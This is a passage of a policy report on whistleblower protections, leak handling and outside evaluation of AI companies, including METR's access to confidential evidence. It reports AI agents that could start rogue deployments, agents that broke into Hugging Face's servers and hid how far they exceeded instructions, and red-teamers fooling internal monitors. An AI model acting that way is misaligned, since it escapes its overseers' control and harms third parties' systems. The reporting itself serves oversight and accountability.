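These figures are not a good guide to what an AI employee should expect. The lists contain famous cases, and a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous, so the true rate of retaliation may well be lower. The sample also leaves out people who reported something and got nowhere, and those who decided to stay silent. Almost three-quarters of the cases were American. Even if the sample were representative, 30 cases are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

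This most affects the finding on anonymity. Only four people sought it, and two of them, Winner and Chelsea Manning, later lost it. Manning, an American soldier who leaked military files to WikiLeaks, had confided in someone online, who reported her. One of the two who kept it was the Panama Papers source. Beri and Baker could not establish whether that source was an insider, and an outsider would not appear in the staff access logs. Four cases are too few to show how often anonymity fails, especially since anonymous sources whom nobody identifies are less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

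AIWI's collection gives a very different impression. AIWI found more than 70 cases and has published 22 that concern AI safety or frontier AI companies. Of these, 16 (73%) are anonymous. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and six concern OpenAI and five xAI. The other six cases are about named people, including Frances Haugen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who campaigned for a "right to warn". Another, Shane Jones, complained publicly about Microsoft's image generator and still works at the company.

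AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but cases with no effect are less likely to become well known. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies and did not contact the companies. The collection is useful as a list of what insiders have alleged, but it is much weaker evidence that they were right.

Half of the people in the 30 cases first reported the problem inside their organisation, and at least 83% eventually went to somebody outside. Most of AIWI's named whistleblowers also started internally. This is usually the responsible thing to do, but it leaves a record that could help a company identify a consortium's source. If 5 people had opened both leaked documents and one of them had already complained to a manager about the same problem, the company would probably suspect that person first.

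At least two-thirds of the people in the 30 cases first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. That is fairly quick for a fraud that lasts several years, but slow compared with how often AI companies replace their models.

### Anonymous intake and legal advice

Anonymous intake lets someone send a message or file without revealing who they are, even to the recipient. Newsrooms often use SecureDrop, which sources reach through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Sources should use their own device and home or public internet, since an employer may monitor a work laptop. Reporters can ask follow-up questions through the same system without learning the source's name.

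SecureDrop only protects the delivery. If five people opened the leaked file and four can prove they were on holiday when it leaked, the employer can still identify the source. Anonymity also makes the evidence harder to check, because reporters can't easily tell whether the source works where they claim to. Reporters might ask for a badge or a payslip, but a thief or a court could then use it to identify the source.

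Anyone who accepts anonymous tips also needs enough people to read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people review such tips, or about 500 to 830 tips per person a year. An AI consortium would get far fewer, but judging each one might require someone who understands training runs.

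Insiders are usually better off talking to a lawyer before a reporter. A lawyer can explain whether a regulator would be a safer place to go, which depends heavily on each country's statutes. Lawyers can also warn against copying more files than necessary, and can sometimes pass on a tip without naming the client. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free and lists organisations that offer grants for legal costs. Its Third Opinion service lets people clarify a concern anonymously before acting on it. This may be especially helpful in AI, where an engineer might see something alarming without knowing whether it breaks any rule.

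Beri and Baker recommend advice of this kind as part of a government whistleblower office, along with a ban on retaliation and a share of any fine for the whistleblower. The New York City Council is considering similar rewards, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A consortium couldn't ban retaliation or collect fines. But in at least 40% of the 30 cases, the person had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a consortium with a record like the ICIJ's could reduce that doubt.

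### Information escrow

None of these tools removes the danger of being the first to report a problem. The first person faces the company with no one to back them up, so everybody has a reason to wait for someone else. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called this the first-mover disadvantage and proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows* (2012). An information escrow is a service that holds a report sealed until a set condition is met. For example, an employee could deposit a sexual harassment complaint to be released only if someone else complained about the same person.

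Callisto, an American non-profit, built a system like this for reporting sexual assault at universities. Survivors can record who assaulted them, and the system looks for other survivors who have named the same person. Originally, when it found a match, it sent the reports to the university. In a later version, a lawyer first contacts the survivors and explains their options, so a match doesn't commit them to anything.

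Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology and elsewhere, offers a "digital safe" based on a similar idea. An insider can deposit encrypted information and either ask for help at once or wait to see whether others come forward with something similar. This is probably the existing service closest to what an AI consortium would need. Two engineers who each know half of a story could each deposit their half without knowing about the other.

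Matching reports would be harder than it is for Callisto, which can compare the identities of the people named. One employee of an AI company might report that "the March evaluation never finished" and another that "leadership approved the launch early". Someone would have to unseal and read both reports to notice that they may be about the same test. A company could also deposit a fake report to find out whether anyone else had complained. A fake report would be less useful to the company if a lawyer spoke to each depositor separately and didn't introduce them to each other.

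The main cost of escrow is delay. Suppose 10 people know that their company skipped a test. Without escrow, each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. With escrow they feel safer, and each has a 5% chance per year of making a deposit, but the service releases nothing until it has two. If they all decide independently, the chances that somebody outside learns about the test are:

| | Within one year | Within three years |
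|---|---|---|
| 10 people know, no escrow | 10% | 26% |
| 10 people know, escrow | 9% | 43% |
| 4 people know, no escrow | 4% | 11% |
| 4 people know, escrow | 1% | 10% |

When 10 people know a secret, escrow is no better in the first year, even though each person is five times as likely to come forward. After three years it is clearly better, and it always produces at least two witnesses. When only 4 people know, it is still slightly worse after three years. So escrow works least well for secrets that very few people know, which is also when a company could most easily identify a lone source.

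The first person to deposit a report may wait a long time for a match. If nine colleagues also know about the problem, there is a 63% chance that none of them deposits a report in the following year and the first report stays sealed. A late match on a harassment complaint can still stop someone who is harassing others, but a report that a company is about to deploy a dangerous model may be useless by then.

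A time limit would help. The service could agree with the depositor that, if no match appears within three months, a lawyer will ask whether they want to go ahead alone, keep waiting or withdraw the report. Three months is too long if the danger is urgent, so the insider should probably skip escrow and go straight to a lawyer.

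## What does the law allow in different countries?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in California has an internal report. It shows that staff began using a new model widely before the company finished a safety test it had promised in its published policy. The engineer sends the report to a non-profit in Brussels that runs an AI consortium, and the non-profit shares it with a newspaper in London.

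The newspaper that publishes the evidence has fairly good legal protection, but the engineer who supplied it has very little. The engineer would be much safer taking the same report to California's attorney general, but then the public might never see it.

### The engineer in California

The company could sue the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement and for disclosing a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Knowing that the test came late is worth little to a competitor, but the report might also describe how the model works. Katyal (2019) notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders can't tell whether something is a trade secret until they have seen it, so companies can use the label fairly freely.

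In the United States, prison is possible but unlikely. *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum of 10 years for stealing a trade secret or knowingly receiving a stolen one. But a prosecutor has to prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew that the owner would be harmed. An engineer who wants to warn the public probably doesn't fit that description. A civil lawsuit is the greater risk, because the company wouldn't have to prove the same intent.

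The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides an exception. A person is immune from trade-secret claims if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity is narrow:

- The official must work for the federal government, a state or a local authority, so a European regulator doesn't count.
- A danger that breaks no law isn't enough.
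- It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the document.
- It covers claims under trade-secret law, so the company might still sue over the confidentiality agreement.

The statute allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so a consortium that passed the report on to the attorney general might argue that it was the indirect route. The argument seems weak if the consortium also plans to publish, because the only purpose of the disclosure has to be reporting the violation.

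California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees a second kind of protection. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

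- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model evading its developer's control.
- The company has violated the transparency rules in SB 53 itself.

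The rule about violations is more useful for checking what companies say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) seems to overlook this rule when it says that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The engineer's report is evidence of such a violation, so nobody would have to show that the late test could have killed 50 people.

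An engineer who doesn't work on safety isn't a covered employee under California's SB 53. However, SB 53 leaves in place an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report a violation of law to the government. That law would protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken its own framework, though the protection would be much weaker for a warning about something dangerous but legal.

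Another gap, possibly a large one, is that SB 53's transparency rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, so a false statement about one of those models might not violate SB 53. An employee could still report a catastrophic risk from one of them, because the law's reporting provisions also cover a frontier developer's smaller models.

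The table shows whom the engineer could tell, assuming that they meet the other conditions.

| The engineer tells | Federal trade-secret immunity | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Not needed | Yes |
| Their own lawyer | Yes | Not listed |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| A federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| The EU's AI Office | No | No |
| METR | No | No |
| A newspaper | No | No |

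A researcher who warned METR about a violation would therefore gain no protection from either law, even if their employer had invited METR in.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who is dismissed after making a protected report must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees, because an employer can usually find another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, because most risks to children from a chatbot don't meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

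Reporting to the attorney general is also a poor way to inform the public. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a newspaper can't use that law to get them. From 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, combined information about the reports each year.

### New York and Congress in late 2026

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, would have given broader protection than California does, covering contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed these protections entirely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates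 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The loss is probably smaller than it looks. New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as the exception among the states for this reason. But the worker has to report to a supervisor or a public body, so the law wouldn't cover a report to the non-profit in Brussels either.

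Congress has several proposals, but none had become law by mid-November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even one that breaks no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Congress almost always passes that bill, so the amendment is the best chance of a federal law. Lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

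The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. But it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose their protection under SB 53.

### The non-profit in Brussels

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff, which makes it much broader than SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act's whistleblower provisions build on this directive. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report infringements of the AI Act.

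It would do little for the engineer, whose job and contract are in California. A colleague in the company's Dublin office would be much better protected for leaking the same report, although even they couldn't normally go straight to a newspaper. The directive protects a public disclosure only if one of these conditions holds:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or up to six if the authority can justify it.
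- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to fear that going to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because someone would destroy the evidence.

The directive's preamble treats giving information to a civil society organisation as a public disclosure, so sending the report to the non-profit would have to meet the same conditions. Somebody who reported to the company first and then to the authority might have to wait six to nine months before going public.

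The report also has to concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act probably covers many of the models that SB 53's transparency rules miss. But it applies mainly to models a company offers in the EU. It is unclear whether a company would breach the Act by using a model internally before finishing a test.

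The non-profit itself could face a lawsuit for receiving a secret it knew someone had leaked. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires courts to dismiss such a claim if the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression, including media freedom. They must also dismiss it if the disclosure revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and the person acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct is broader than lawbreaking, so a broken safety promise may well count. These exceptions aren't limited to journalists, but a small non-profit might have to pay for a long court case to find out whether it qualified. It would have a better chance if it removed the details of how the model works before sharing the report.

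The US federal trade-secret statute could also apply to an organisation in Brussels. It covers conduct abroad if somebody committed part of the offence in the United States, and the engineer sent the report from California. A company that won in an American court would struggle to collect from a Belgian organisation with no money or staff in the United States. The ICIJ, which is based in Washington, would be much easier to pursue.

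### Raphaël Halet's 16 documents

The main European judgment on leaks about legal conduct arose from an ICIJ investigation. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC. In 2012 he gave a French journalist, Edouard Perrin, 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. A colleague, Antoine Deltour, had already leaked a much larger set showing how such companies obtained favourable tax deals. Perrin used some of Halet's documents in a television programme, and the ICIJ put all 16 online in 2014 as part of LuxLeaks.

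Luxembourg prosecuted all three men. Its courts acquitted Perrin and fined Halet €1,000. The court that fined Halet accepted that the documents were of public interest, but thought they added nothing essential or new and that the public interest in them didn't outweigh the harm to PwC.

Halet took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. It considers six things when somebody leaks from their workplace:

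1. whether they could have used another channel
2. whether the information was authentic
3. whether they acted in good faith
4. how much the public interest gained
5. how much harm the disclosure did
6. how severe the punishment was.

A panel of seven judges ruled against Halet in 2021 by 5 votes to 2. In February 2023 the court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling by 12 votes to 5 and found that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression. The tax deals were legal, but the Grand Chamber held that the public may have a strong interest in learning about lawful practices too. It also held that a document can contribute to a debate that has already started.

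This is encouraging for an AI consortium, because much of what worries AI employees breaks no law. If the engineer had worked in Belgium, the report would do well on authenticity and public interest. It would do less well on whether other channels were available, since a regulator might have acted on it. The harm to the company would depend on how much technical detail the report revealed.

However, the judgment binds only the members of the Council of Europe, which include Belgium and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Halet also won more than ten years after the leak, and judges looking at the same facts disagreed throughout the case, so a lawyer could hardly promise the next source the same result.

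### The newspaper in London

In 1984 two former employees of Lion Laboratories gave the Daily Express internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser the company sold to the police. Lion obtained an injunction, but the English Court of Appeal lifted it. Nobody disputed that the documents were confidential, but the court gave more weight to the risk that inaccurate readings would convict innocent drivers. A leak about a late safety test on an AI model that millions of people use seems comparable, though a newspaper would have to explain who could have been harmed.

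The company might then ask a court to make the newspaper name its source. Under section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a court can order this only if it is necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. "The interests of justice" can be a broad ground. English courts used it to order William Goodwin, a trainee reporter at The Engineer, to say who had told him about a company's financial problems, and fined him £5,000 when he refused. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 1996, so a newspaper would have a better argument today.

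A leaked document can reveal its source even if nobody names them. In 1983 a court ordered The Guardian to return a leaked government memo. The paper complied, and markings on the memo helped investigators identify Sarah Tisdall, a junior civil servant, who went to prison. A consortium in Brussels could reduce this risk by letting a newspaper read a leaked report on the consortium's platform without keeping a copy, as the ICIJ did for Yle.

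### What an American partner could publish

The consortium would probably want an American newspaper to publish at the same time, because American courts rarely punish the press for printing true information about public affairs. The leading case is Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two Pennsylvania teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. A local activist found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it.

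The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Vopper was not liable, even though he had reason to know that the recording was illegal. He had played no part in making it, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public matter. An American newspaper that received the engineer's report from Brussels could defend itself on similar grounds.

However, the court expressly left open whether its reasoning would protect "disclosures of trade secrets or domestic gossip". Two of the six justices also wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow, noting that the call had involved a threat of violence.

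Lower courts have disagreed about whether they can block the publication of trade secrets. In 1999 a federal judge refused to stop Robert Lane, who ran a website about Ford cars, from publishing the company's confidential documents. But in 2003, in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, California's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not rule out an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court saw the program as technical information with little bearing on public debate. A newspaper would therefore have a strong case for reporting that the AI developer finished its test late, and a much weaker one for printing its training method.

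Reporters could also lose their protection by getting involved before the documents are leaked. A general invitation to send documents is normal journalism, but if a reporter asks the engineer to copy a particular training log, or explains how to get past the access controls, it becomes much harder to argue that the newspaper had no part in the leak. The simpler method, showing an employee a public statement and asking whether it matches what they have seen, is safer here too, although the employee could still be breaking a contract by answering.

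### How Swiss law kept Swiss reporters out

In some countries, a journalist can commit a crime just by passing on a leaked document. The Suisse Secrets investigation of February 2022 began when a source gave Süddeutsche Zeitung data on more than 18,000 accounts at Credit Suisse. The newspaper shared the data with OCCRP and 46 other news outlets around the world.

None of these partners was Swiss. Since 2015, Article 47 of Switzerland's Banking Act has applied to anyone who passes on leaked client data, including journalists, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Tamedia, a Swiss newspaper group that had worked on the Panama Papers, did not take part because it decided the risk of prosecution was too great.

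The law didn't prevent publication, because the other partners were beyond its reach. But it excluded the reporters who were likely to know most about Swiss banking. An AI consortium would suffer an equivalent loss if it had to exclude its reporters in San Francisco, who know the companies and many of their staff. Bartnicki makes that unlikely, at least for documents that aren't classified.

A consortium could let an excluded partner work from public records and its own interviews without giving it access to the files. This would be better than nothing, but the partner couldn't check evidence it hadn't read. The consortium should also get legal advice in each country before it gives anyone access, because the advice may come too late once a partner has read a document.

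### Would a technical evaluator count as a journalist?

The newspaper in London would need an evaluator such as METR to explain the engineer's report. If the evaluator knew the engineer's name, a court might order it to reveal the name. Journalists often have legal protection against such orders that other people lack.

California's shield law covers reporters, editors, publishers and others connected with a newspaper or other periodical, and courts have interpreted it fairly broadly. In O'Grady v. Superior Court (2006), a California appeals court ruled that the operators of two websites did not have to reveal who had leaked them details of an unreleased Apple product, although Apple regarded the details as a trade secret. METR regularly publishes its findings online, so it would have a reasonable claim to similar protection. A laboratory that only advised a newsroom privately would have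 a weaker claim.

The company could avoid relying on the California law by bringing its trade-secret claim in federal court. There is no federal shield law, and the Supreme Court decided in Branzburg v. Hayes (1972) that reporters can't refuse to testify to a grand jury merely because they promised confidentiality. Many federal courts give journalists some protection in civil cases, but an evaluator would first have to persuade the judge that it was doing journalism.

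Evaluators probably have a stronger position in Europe, where the law depends more on what somebody does than on their job title. Section 10 in Britain protects any person responsible for a publication. Belgium's Constitutional Court extended that country's source-protection law beyond professional journalists in 2006. The European Media Freedom Act, whose rules on sources have applied since August 2025, also protects people who might know a source's identity because of a regular relationship with a news organisation. An evaluator that works with the same newspaper on every investigation would therefore be safer than one the newspaper consults only once.

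Source protection wouldn't release an evaluator from its own contracts. If METR had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company and then commented on a leaked report, the company could argue that METR had used what it learned under that agreement. Reporters don't normally have this problem, because they don't sign agreements with the companies they investigate. A consortium would be sensible to choose an evaluator with no current agreement with the company, though there may be few.

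Evaluators can also get into trouble without handling a leaked document. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who tests a public model to check a claim might lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, like the one that protects people who look for security flaws in software. This would help a consortium repeat a test described in a leak, but it wouldn't help with the engineer's report, because outsiders can't test a model that the company has used only internally.

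## What happened when AI companies showed confidential evidence to outside evaluators?

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine confidential evidence about their most capable models. This is the closest rival AI companies have come to pooling such evidence, and it didn't require leaks.

### Four rivals in one report

METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that companies use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

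1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers).
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
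5. METR wrote one public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it very robust. It reported this conclusion for the four companies as a group, so readers can't tell whether one was much worse than the others.

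The pilot provides some support for the claim that pooling evidence reveals things single sources cannot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) combines incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies in one chart, which shows how far each agent exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. Companies may define a "serious" incident differently, but this matters less if one assessor places every incident on the same scale. The chart still can't show how often incidents happen, because the companies chose which private ones to report.

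Pooling also gave the companies some protection, since METR let them anonymise facts about themselves. That protection was limited because there were only four companies, and each could tell that any anonymous fact that wasn't its own came from one of the other three.

METR seems to have been the only party that saw all four sets of evidence. In the Panama Papers investigation, hundreds of reporters could search the same files and notice one another's mistakes, but nobody outside METR could do that here.

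### Silent exits and missing comparisons

METR published a list of the pilot's weaknesses. The first is that a company could leave at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce its departure.

Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this and three of them have a serious problem. Two of the three read their private reports and quietly leave. The public report then covers eight companies, one of which has the problem, so readers conclude that it affects about 13% of companies when the true figure is 30%. METR does not suggest that any company left the pilot, but under these terms readers wouldn't know if one had.

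METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that METR did not mark as redacted.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This is probably the most serious weakness for a consortium, because comparison is a large part of the reason for pooling evidence. If one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the other three, METR was well placed to notice, but readers of the public report would have had trouble finding out.

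METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as a careful newspaper often would. But METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

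METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. It lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which it produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. METR can evaluate a released American model without permission, and says it occasionally does, but it can't see an unreleased one unless the developer agrees.

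Four companies joined this consortium, even though the invented embargo example in an earlier section suggested that companies wouldn't join one if they had to reveal things about themselves. They probably joined in part because the terms that weakened the report also meant they had fairly little to lose by taking part.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next large exercise examined one company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they also held about 15 interviews.

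The data went far beyond what outsiders normally see. It included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader than what METR measured. Brinsa attributes the judgement to "most" of the staff who did the work, so it wasn't unanimous.

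The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

| Calculation | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
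| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it is very uncertain about that figure. If the rate doubled and the effects of the different causes simply add up, Anthropic would have sped up by roughly 20% even without the extra help from AI.

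Confidential evidence made a real difference to what evaluators could conclude about the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise kept to its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Mowshowitz, some people at METR had expected much less acceleration, so they do not seem to have been looking for this result.

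### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed from the assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a rival would learn a lot from knowing which of Anthropic's methods had improved most. But Anthropic would have a commercial motive for hiding the same facts even without any safety concern, so readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

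Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the evidence it couldn't publish makes a stronger case than the evidence it could. He may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. Publishing everything might have improved the debate, but not resolved it.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been mundane, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety work. Still, the share of computing power that goes to safety is a figure that a company might advertise and nobody outside could confirm.

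METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. It noted too that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also shared the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) thought the company had generally represented the evidence clearly.

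METR was much tougher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly calibrated answers to such surveys tend to be. So METR is clearly willing to criticise a company that gives it access.

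METR gave readers an outside opinion of the February report's argument, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence private.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The public version expressed more confidence than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. Brinsa, drawing on METR's account, adds that Anthropic thought its private central estimate of the speed-up, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. That partly justifies the public wording. But Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

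The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the later assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

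This is probably the best example so far of an access channel doing what a leak might have done. A leaked copy of the private report would have exposed the same gap in wording, but METR exposed it with the company's cooperation, knew what the figures meant, and put nobody's job at risk. To its credit, Anthropic evidently left this in, though it had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

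### What METR learned about OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company gave METR access for what METR calls a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Hugging Face could presumably see from its own records what the agents had done to its servers, but it couldn't see how they had reasoned or worked together inside OpenAI, so outsiders needed OpenAI's help to find out. In the letter quoted earlier, the senator asked why OpenAI had supplied data from only a limited period. That question is worth asking in any inquiry where the subject chooses which files to share.

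In a separate exercise, an employee from METR and another from Redwood Research, also an AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. In March, a METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and fooled or disabled some of the monitors with modest effort.

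These findings could hardly have come from a leak, because nobody had written them down. Leaked documents can expose weaknesses that are already known, but someone has to test the system to find new ones.

The Hugging Face incident also strengthened the case for giving evaluators access earlier. Outside testers have often received a model shortly before its public release, when training is complete. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, might have had a chance to catch it.

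### The White House accord

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies at the meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was critical and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

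According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that promise while showing them very little. Altman's promise was much stronger because it specified the kind of access. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance services, also raises the question in *Schellman CEO* of who checks the evaluators.

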